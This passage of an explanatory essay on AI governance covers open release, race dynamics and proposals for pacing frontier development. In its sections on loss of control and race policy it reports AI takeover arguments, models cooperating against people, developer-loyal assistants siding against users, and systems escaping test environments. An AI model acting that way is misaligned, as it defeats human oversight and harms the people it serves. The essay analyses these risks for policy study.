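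If AI multiplied q by the same factor, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would become 1.4 percent, or 2.6 percent at the top of the interval. This is somewhat reassuring if the risk was low to begin with and access to AI doesn't lead more people to try to cause one.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps at which a real attacker might well fail.

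The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models. The participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so people with AI asked for the correct materials no more often than people without it. Later models may not make those mistakes. Hong and colleagues write that specialised biology systems released since the trial already make far fewer, and that the results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

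The need for manual skill is another obstacle, and it may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. A better chatbot won't give anyone that skill, although automated laboratory equipment might make it unnecessary. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. There are far fewer of them than novices, but each would have a much higher q.

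Governments could also keep q low without controlling any AI model. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own synthesis machines. Such a measure protects only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

### Releases that nobody can take back

"We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes, and a company likewise cannot un-publish a model's weights. A company that finds its hosted model helping people to make poisons can add a filter the same day. If it has published the weights, it can release a safer successor, but people can keep the old copies and train them to stop refusing harmful requests. Before publishing, the company therefore has to judge what people with tools that don't exist yet will be able to do with the model years later.

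A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is has good reason to wait, because it can still publish the model six months later but can't undo publishing it too early. But waiting could also do permanent harm if whoever holds the model uses the time to seize power irreversibly. And if a rival publishes an equivalent model a few months later, waiting achieves little beyond giving defenders those months to prepare.

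Much of the technology can no longer be recalled. In a 2026 paper, RAND argues that open-weight models, commercial systems and millions of AI agents are spreading faster than any government can track, and that rules written for a few frontier companies can't deal with the risks. It also argues that these systems together already amount to a distributed superintelligence, because they can do things that no single model can. That is a very loose use of the word, since any large market can also do things that none of its members can do alone. The point about regulation holds regardless, because a law that makes six companies test their models has no effect on an altered copy running on a rented server.

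People who want to keep dangerous AI in a few hands can't retrieve models that have already been released, and supporters of open release can't rely on rules for developers to prevent misuse.

### Rivals that keep improving

Even if nobody wants mass destruction, distribution might fail because the balance of power it creates doesn't last. Seth Herd makes this argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but the power from an AI that can design better AI or new weapons keeps growing, so people who are equally strong today may be very unequal in a year.

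How quickly rivals become unequal depends on the growth equation for self-improvement. Suppose two rivals have the same compute and don't learn from each other, but one starts with software that is 10 percent better. Suppose also that b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1. If k, the return to research effort, is 1.2, the lead grows to 45 percent by the time the leader's software has doubled ten times. If k is 1, the lead stays at 10 percent, and if k is 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 percent. The balance between rivals is therefore unstable when k is greater than b, which is also the condition for self-improvement to accelerate. Nobody has established whether that condition holds.

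Rivals would also copy each other, which helps the one behind. But the leader could attack the others, and Herd expects a leading AI to advise its owners to sabotage competing projects. He thinks a lasting balance between near-equals is unlikely, except perhaps between the United States and China, where nuclear weapons might deter sabotage.

Someone could try to preserve the balance by monitoring every site where people might build superweapons or stronger AI. But as chips and manufacturing become more efficient, the sites get smaller and monitoring them has to become more intrusive. That would concentrate power again, in whoever did the monitoring.

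Herd concludes that once AI can take over the world or build something that can, the fewer people who control it, the better. He would prefer that nobody build it until there is a better plan, and he supports the open release of today's models and probably the next generation. His case rests on an unusual view of human nature. He argues that most people wish others well more than they wish them harm, and that tyrants have been cruel mainly out of greed, fear of being overthrown, or ignorance. He thinks a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and well informed, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent for the people most likely to gain control.

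One reader replied that this sounded like "the real dictatorship has never been tried", and objected that ordinary evil doesn't require sadism, only a willingness to hurt others for a small gain. Herd answered that a ruler whose AI can outproduce everyone else wouldn't profit from hurting people. That addresses plunder as a motive, but a ruler might also want admiration or religious conformity, which abundance doesn't provide. Herd himself lists the desire for adulation as a risk.

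History isn't encouraging either. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium and at the same time the absolute ruler of the Congo, where his regime caused enormous suffering. The Belgians were better able to restrain him than the Congolese were. Herd blames the rubber trade, but Leopold was equally greedy in both countries.

A better reply to Herd is that the danger depends on whether powerholders can act alone, as well as on how many there are. Suppose any powerful person has a 5 percent chance of wanting to do something monstrous. If three such people each have their own superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them does it is 14 percent. If they share one system that acts only when all three agree, the chance is about one in 8,000 if their characters are independent, and higher in practice because people who take power together tend to be alike. Still, adding people increases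 the danger when each can attack alone and reduces it when each can stop the others. Herd himself thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than a single ruler. Having the 10,000 to 1 million powerholders that Forethought favours would likewise be much safer if they made decisions together than if each had private superweapons.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes a compromise for a world where attack is easier than defense. Governments would run the strongest AI centrally and let everyone use it, for instance to develop new medicines, but the AI would refuse to help with weapons. The essay suggests that most people might do well even if this led to a dictatorship, because AI would make goods so abundant. However, they would depend on the operator's goodwill unless someone outside could veto how the operator used the system.

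### Systems that obey nobody

So far, the people who hold an AI system have been able to direct it. If they can't direct a future system, giving a country its own copy exposes it to the danger without giving it any power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as half of a dilemma, because general AI may take over if it pursues its own goals, and can help people do terrible things if it does what they want. The takeover argument is that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of goals, so systems with very different aims would have the same reason to try it. After reviewing the objections it considers strongest, the paper concludes that this argument is credible but not established.

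More holders also mean more chances of a mistake, even if nobody intends harm. The formula is the same as for misuse: if each of 100 operators has an independent 1 percent chance of letting a dangerous system escape, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

An AI system can also remain under its developer's control but not its users'. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a system "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues what its developers intend, and notes that this may leave its users with less control. A million people could each have an assistant that seems independent, while every copy sides with its developer whenever the company's interests are at stake. Copies also share accidental faults. Zuckerberg wants many agents to watch one another, but if they all run on one model, they may all miss the same problem.

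Different models might fail in different ways, but they could also cooperate against people. Bales says in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this depends on whether the models can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything to offer them as allies, and whether the models can make deals with each other more easily than with humans.

Bales also provides much of the reply to this objection by distinguishing several things that "losing power to AI" can mean. AI systems might dominate people by forcing them to do things without any right to. They might incapacitate people, so that nobody can get food and shelter or build a good life. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, so that people no longer influence where civilisation goes. The most radical of these outcomes require extremely powerful AI systems, and Bales considers the case for expecting such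 power speculative. He also raises the possibility that if some AI systems cared about people and others didn't, the first group might set up safeguards against the second, a protection that a single uncontrolled system would not provide.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI directly. A bank's customers don't run its computers, for example, but the law and their freedom to move their money protect what matters to them. Such protection needs a limit that the AI can't remove, which gets harder to guarantee as AI becomes more capable.

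A system that nobody can control doesn't give power to whoever has it, whether that is one company or many. The risk of losing control is therefore a stronger reason not to build such a system than to keep it in one place, although fewer copies would mean fewer chances for one to escape.

### Losing influence one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner, nobody attacked anyone, and thousands of firms shared the market. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

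About 60 percent of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of output. Ordinary people have money to buy things like coffee mainly because somebody needs their work. If machines replace that work, the money by default stops going to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

Control can pass from people to AI without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. AI workers never tire, a firm can copy them for the cost of the computing power, and nobody pays social security contributions for them. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Suppose, for illustration, that firms run by AI start with a tenth of a market and grow 20 percent faster each year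 than firms run by people. They will have about nine-tenths of it after 24 years, even if no human manager chooses to hand over control.

These changes also reinforce each other. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

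This problem is especially serious for plans that spread only access or weights. Competition drives the process, and giving more firms good AI increases competition.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines how long AI systems that act for themselves would have reason to cooperate with people. As the systems stop depending on people, they gain less from trading with them, and eventually nothing. Peace is secure only while the AI's losses from doing without human work and from fighting add up to more than the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 5 percent of all resources, and the AI would lose 3 percent by doing without their work and 4 percent by fighting. It has reason to keep the peace, because 7 is more than 5. Once human work is worth nothing to it, it would lose only the 4 percent, which is less than people need. Salib and Goldstein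 (2026) have proposed giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts, but this has the same limitation.

If the economy grew so much that people needed only 1 percent of it, the prospect of losses from conflict would be enough on its own to protect that share. According to the paper, however, people need land, food and energy, and an AI that could outbid them for these would leave them with less.

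In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on sociological grounds. He objects that, in its scenario, all feedback makes matters worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it while they still have them. But Jedlička also thinks that expecting very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

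Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic, political and cultural pressure could make it hard for them to coordinate. Jedlička is right that they underrate opposition, at least in the early years, when a strike can still stop production.

People may still have power through voting after strikes lose their force. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a legal form for AI agents. Some worry that A-corps would speed up disempowerment, but the paper responds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also redistribute income to workers whose jobs disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect these powers to weaken as states stop depending on their citizens. People who want a guaranteed income from AI, or a say in how companies use it, would therefore do well to secure it while employers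 and governments still need them.

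## Whether openness speeds up or slows the race

Publishing AI research can both speed up and slow down the race. A company that can download a rival's model or read how the rival built it needs less time and money to catch up, so more companies can compete near the frontier and leads get shorter. But publishing also removes much of the reason to hurry, since a company that gives its discoveries to everybody gains little by making them first. Openness protects people from concentrated power but causes more accidents if the first effect is stronger, and it could reduce both dangers if the second is stronger.

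### What to publish, and when

Nick Bostrom examined the problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), less than two years after OpenAI's founders promised to share their work. He treats openness as varying in kind and degree. Even the most open laboratory could be more open, for example by installing webcams and microphones so outsiders could follow its meetings.

Bostrom expects nearly every kind of openness to do good in the short term, because code and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy. The effect is less clear over a period long enough for new research. Companies invest in research partly to earn monopoly profits, and they might invest less if competitors could copy everything. They would still have other reasons to invest. Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and a company may own something that its discovery makes more valuable.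 For example, a mining company that finds a better way to extract ore still profits from using it on its own deposits, even if every competitor copies the method.

His main long-term worry is that openness would bring competitors close together just when AI becomes dangerous. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough competitors near the frontier, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

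Sharing can also reduce the pressure to race. Developers who expect to benefit fully from AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, provided they believe the winner will share. Bostrom points out that the compromise of publishing freely now and stopping when AI gets dangerous defeats this purpose, because openness that a company can end whenever it likes is not a credible commitment to share later. OpenAI now keeps the weights of its best models private, so the worry was reasonable.

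His verdict therefore depends on what developers publish:

| Developers are open about | Likely effect | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Leads shrink, so pausing gets harder | Good early on, risky near the end |
| Safety methods | Everyone can build safer systems | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
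| Goals and governance | Rivals trust each other more | Generally good |

He doesn't separately assess the effect of publishing data. But if everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in their data and compute, so publishing data would narrow leads further.

It is unclear whether general openness favours safety research over capability research. Safety researchers already publish much of their work, so a general move toward openness would speed up capability research more. But developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, where feedback is more objective, so safety work may gain more from outside criticism.

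The case for sharing safety methods is much stronger, and Gan's model of three racing developers supports it. If developers learned twice as much from each month of safety work, as they might if they shared all of it, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 44 percent, even though they would again use part of the gain to go faster.

### If every finding were public at once

Gan reaches a much more favourable conclusion than Bostrom about openness in capability research, but only for an ideal case in which every firm publishes every finding immediately. All firms then build on the same findings and reach each level of capability on the same day. Gan calls this open source, though it goes much further than releasing a model's weights.

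If firms publish all their research, each firm's work brings every firm's arrival date forward equally. Working harder therefore doesn't raise a firm's chance of winning the prize for commercial leadership, which stays at 1/N, where N is the number of firms.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. Suppose one of three firms does enough extra research to bring its own date forward by three days. In the private race, the firm gains three days, but the industry's hazard rises only as much as if all three firms had hurried by one day. If the firm publishes, the same research adds the same hazard but brings the common date forward by only one day. The firm then faces the same danger for a third of the benefit, which is the trade-off the industry faces.

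To put this in symbols, let z be the firms' average research share, which sets the common pace. T(z) is the arrival date, H(z) the cumulative hazard, r the monthly discount rate, B the business that each firm keeps in any case, and Π the prize. Each firm's expected payoff is

e^(−H(z)) · e^(−r·T(z)) · (B + Π/N)

No firm can change the last factor by doing more research, so each firm gains from extra research only while the benefit of arriving earlier outweighs the added hazard. It stops when V(z) = r, where V is how much another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard. A common rule leads to the same condition.

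| Arrangement, with three firms | Firms stop slowing down when V falls to | Compute used for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Private findings, speed helps to win the prize | 8.25% a month | 50% |
| Private findings, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% a month | 0.33% |
| Every finding published at once | 0.25% a month | 0.06% |

The 0.06 percent is an average, so one firm could spend 0.18 percent while the other two did nothing and read its papers.

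Gan also assumes that sharing doesn't make research more efficient, so three firms that each spend half their compute on research and publish everything advance no faster than one of them would alone. This is unrealistic, but dropping the assumption wouldn't change the pace of progress in the model. If sharing tripled the progress from each unit of research, firms would do a third as much research, because they choose their pace by weighing hazard against delay.

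### Delay, secrecy and foreign rivals

Real releases fall short of this ideal because firms publish late, keep some research to themselves, and cannot keep published findings from foreign rivals.

If firms delay publication, they still have some reason to race. With Gan's fitted value for how much speed matters, a firm six months ahead of two rivals tied with each other has a 44 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three tie. With a one-month lead, its chance is only 35 percent. Publishing fairly promptly would therefore remove most of the advantage of being ahead, if firms published everything.

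Secret research is harder to deal with. A firm does best if it reads everybody else's findings and publishes none of its own. In Gan's formulas for firms with separate frontiers, a private one-month head start at the coordinated pace is worth 2.75 percent of a firm's expected payoff, while the firm's own share of the added hazard is less than 0.1 percent. Somebody would have to check that firms publish everything, and unpublished work is hard to find.

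Open-weight releases leave out much of what a rival would need. The weights can be public while the training data, source code and most of the development process stay private (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals. A foreign company that reads American findings and publishes nothing is in the same position as a secretive American one. Sharing findings only with American companies would require a way to keep everyone else from getting them.

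Secrecy might not delay foreign companies for long either. Commey argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent another way. A well-funded competitor might steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released in another country. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, compared with 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. Publication would then help a determined rival less than it helps small organisations. But a year is three times the four-month lag between the best closed and open models, so if rivals needed that long, secrecy would still be very valuable to a leader.

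Another route is distillation, which means training a model on a rival's answers. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The claims are contested, and nobody has ruled on them.

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's answers, may narrow the gap between them more on short tests than on the long research projects that matter most for self-improvement. If the copy has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something the original wouldn't, it will go off course at least once in about 10 percent of ten-step tasks, but in 87 percent of 200-step tasks. The original learned through trial and error how to recover from its own mistakes, and the copy doesn't learn this from the original's answers.

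### When exchange speeds up the research itself

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how one developer's improvements speed up another's research, an effect Gan leaves out. The central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use. It is the boost an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away.

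Several developers can pass this threshold together even if none could alone. If two equal developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair's combined number is 1.1 and progress amplifies itself.

Burtsev then compares three invented scenarios in which capability runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the present way of doing research. AGI is at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Times are in years from 2026 until the first developer reaches each level. Without self-improvement, AGI would take 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to fit expert surveys. Effort is relative to a reference level of 1, and the feedback delay is how long an improvement takes to speed up later research.

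| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | AGI | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 13.4 years | 4.4 years |

The open developers reach both AGI and superintelligence before the closed laboratories, even though they put in less effort and wait longer for each improvement to help. Their gap between the two is also less than half as long, which leaves less time to learn to control AGI before superintelligence arrives.

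These dates mark levels of capability, not when the reproduction number passes 1. The leading closed laboratory starts at exactly 1, and the global network as a whole starts at about 1.15. Burtsev chose all these values for illustration and changed several at once, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from openness. It does show that sharing could outweigh a moderate cut in effort.

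Burtsev fixes developers' effort in advance, setting it a fifth below the reference level for open developers. In Gan's model, firms choose their own effort, and they cut the share of compute they use for research more than 800-fold once they publish everything. Whether openness slows the race therefore depends largely on how much firms would really cut back when they can no longer get ahead.

### What followed DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

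No major release has come close to meeting Gan's conditions. The best-known releases came from followers, while the leaders kept their methods private. These releases are therefore better evidence of how leaders react to closer competition than of what leaders would do if nobody could get ahead.

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

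Competition increased immediately after R1's release. OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released another reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which describes the release as a response to R1. The eleven days between the two releases were too few to develop such a model, so R1 could have affected o3-mini's timing or price but is very unlikely to have caused OpenAI to build it.

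Leading firms also tried to make copying harder. OpenAI suggested on 29 January that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. Taboga describes how companies now withhold or summarise their models' reasoning, slow down accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, and disrupt the networks they use. Some of this began before R1, since it was already unusual in January 2025 for a model to show its reasoning.

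American companies became more open in other ways. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, open-weight models that can run on consumer graphics chips, and Nvidia published training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models. Taboga compares this with how software companies embraced open source but kept charging for the infrastructure and services around it. Such releases spread useful technology, but the companies can still race using the models they don't release.

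R1 doesn't seem to have made leadership less profitable either. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers. Weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of all use slipped from 64 to 62 percent in the year after R1, then fell to 23 percent by July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so cheaper AI had not reduced the demand for chips.

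Customers were also willing to pay much more for closed models, which cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration with other software and the difficulty of switching. The leading companies would keep these advantages even if they published their models.

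Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026 with its weights to follow, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in two other Chinese developers fell, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) by 35 percent and MiniMax by 17 percent. Futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5 percent and those linked to Anthropic by 2 percent. Other news was also moving markets that week, and Taboga doesn't claim that K3 caused the falls. But if investors were reacting to K3 and judged its effects correctly, an open release reduces the prize mainly for other followers, who have less influence on the pace of the race than the leaders do. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model.

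American companies responded to K3 with rapid product releases, according to Taboga. OpenAI stopped some training in August and September, but that was after its own systems had escaped their test environments, so there is no reason to credit K3.

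## Ways to slow the race without giving one party control

In Gan's model, developers who published every finding at once would slow down of their own accord, but no leading developer has done so. Other proposals try to slow the race while companies keep their research private. Somebody then has to decide how fast is too fast and check that everyone complies, and that job carries power of its own. Five arrangements handle this differently:

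| Arrangement | What makes parties comply | Effect on the race | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side wins, then slows down | Nothing, once it has won | Speeds it up until somebody wins | The winner has no equal |
| Voluntary pacing | Reputation, and the hope that rivals follow | Small unless nearly everyone joins | Companies stay in charge |
| Audits without a speed limit | Reputation, perhaps law later | Almost none | Outsiders see a little more |
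| A binding common rule | Inspection and penalties | Large | Rivals stay level, but the regulator gains power |
| Threats or agreements between states | Fear of sabotage, or a shared interest in safety | Depends on what each side can detect | At least two powers remain, unless they merge their projects |

### Winning first and slowing down afterwards

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly for safety. In his view, a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to do extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

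The longer a developer's lead, the more it can reduce risk by slowing down. In Gan's calibration, a developer that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, takes 22 months to get through the takeoff period instead of 18. If its own system were the only dangerous one, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. A four-month lead, roughly the gap between the best closed and open models, would be enough to cover this delay. A developer with a year's lead could reduce the risk to 47 percent, but it would use up its whole lead doing so.

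*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a US sprint to superintelligence is dangerous because the United States might lose, the sprint might provoke a war, or the winner might lose control of its AI.

A larger lead is meant to allow more time for safety work, but it also increases the danger of war, because states have sometimes attacked a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an intelligence explosion visible to the other side might quickly change officials' minds. Taiwan, which makes a large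 share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis to start.

Even if the United States won the race without a war, it would have to intimidate China into accepting an American safety regime or disarm China without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to care enough about alignment to slow down when nobody could force them to. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and an American monopoly could give a dictator in the United States that same opportunity.

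A defender of the plan could argue that an American lead is better than none because China will race anyway, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements that suggest such a goal, and they point out that even the US government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is weak evidence about what a government does in secret. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, an American race to superintelligence could prompt China to start racing too.

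### Pacing by choice

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted countries to be able to slow down later and did not ask anyone to stop now.

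The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the case for the letter's request. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research, including a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99 percent of the research tasks by 2032. It found less evidence on how dangerous this would be and on whether pacing is the right response. The letter contains no specific justification for any of these claims.

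In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Embedded evaluators make a company's later promise to slow down easier to believe, because without them it could keep racing in secret. They don't slow development themselves. OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November, but six days later its chief scientist was still calling for an industry-wide limit, so the companies had evidently not agreed to one.

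Two of the formal models disagree about whether a voluntary limit would last. In Gan's model it would not, because each developer would gain by going faster than the slow pace that is best for all of them together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace if the hazard is high enough, mainly because they can react to each other, unlike Gan's developers. Real companies can also react to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there are more than two of them and some have shown no interest in joining a limit.

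Voluntary pacing creates no new authority, which is its main appeal to people who fear a powerful regulator. But it leaves every important decision with the companies, which choose their own evaluators and can withdraw from a pledge when it becomes expensive.

### Audits without a speed limit

Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the accord came with an executive order, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating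 them.

Each company is to set up four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outsider audits or evaluates them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. They say it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but there are no penalties for now.

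Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because a developer that keeps all these promises still gains as much as before from being faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making companies put more effort into safety. Suppose audits led all three developers in the model to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent. If they kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 46 percent under Gan's formulas. But because safer systems make speed less risky, the developers raise their research share to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

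A developer that puts 25 percent of its compute into safety and 75 percent into research has none left for customers. This is possible in Gan's model because it leaves out the income that customers bring in along the way. A real company needs that income and would probably speed up less. Even so, the 46 percent at an unchanged pace is far above what the common rule achieves.

Catching mistakes may be the main value of audits, but the model can't show how well they do it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure to contain AI agents, and a competent auditor might spot such a weakness without changing how fast any company develops AI. The companies discussed this kind of control with administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies' milestones, none of which concerns the speed of development. They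 agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to announce by the same day how they plan to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by then.

The Accord lets a few outsiders see into each company, but it doesn't require anyone to publish audit results. The government's own reviews raise a similar problem. On 9 September, a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems that supports his executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. If a government sees the strongest systems first, on undisclosed terms, a review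 meant to restrain the companies may mostly strengthen the government.

### A limit that binds everyone

Inspectors would have to check that every developer followed a common rule. The rule's advantage in Gan's model doesn't depend on assuming a risk as high as 75 percent at full speed. If that risk were 25 percent, the rule would still cut it to 3.8 percent.

Such a rule need not leave chips idle. Developers use 45 percent of their compute to serve customers while they race, and nearly 95 percent under the common rule. People would get much more use out of existing models but would wait longer for better ones, and Gan doesn't claim that customers would be better off overall.

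IFP bases its definition of pacing on a similar exchange. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff out of that research. It could use them to spread AI more widely, by serving more users and building new applications, or to make further automation safer, including by preparing society for attacks and accidents.

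A company with 100,000 chips that divided them as Gan's racing developers do would use 50,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety and 45,000 for customers. If it crossed a threshold and moved 40,000 of its research chips, half to safety and half to customers, safety would have five times as many chips as before and customers would have 65,000, an increase of 44 percent. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute, so cutting research from 50,000 chips to 10,000 would reduce its pace by a little more than half.

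The best allocation of chips depends on how strict the limit is. Under Gan's common rule, which is close to a pause, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only from 5.8 to 4.1 percent, so most of the spare compute could go to customers with little loss of safety. IFP envisions a much milder limit, under which it expects that AI might still improve far faster than it does today. Safety work would matter more in that case.

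This proposal is the clearest attempt to make caution and distribution support each other. IFP worries that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it offers to the public, which would give the company a great deal of power. Moving resources from internal research to public access would narrow the gap, since the company would improve its private systems more slowly while outsiders got more use out of the public ones. However, outsiders would gain only access, without getting the company's weights or a say in its decisions.

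An incentive is also weaker than a binding limit, and IFP does not ask for either yet. Its 23 recommendations are preparations. They include laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what runs in it, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would advise the government and the companies. IFP chose measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and tried to avoid any that would disadvantage cautious companies.

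It also proposes tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give the country more time. Aschenbrenner's plan included this too. A longer lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down, but the controls might convince China that it is in a race.

Even a well-enforced rule may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If software efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 after four years, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch. A common rule could allow several years for safety research, but it would become harder to enforce, or more intrusive, the longer it lasted.

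### Threats and agreements between states

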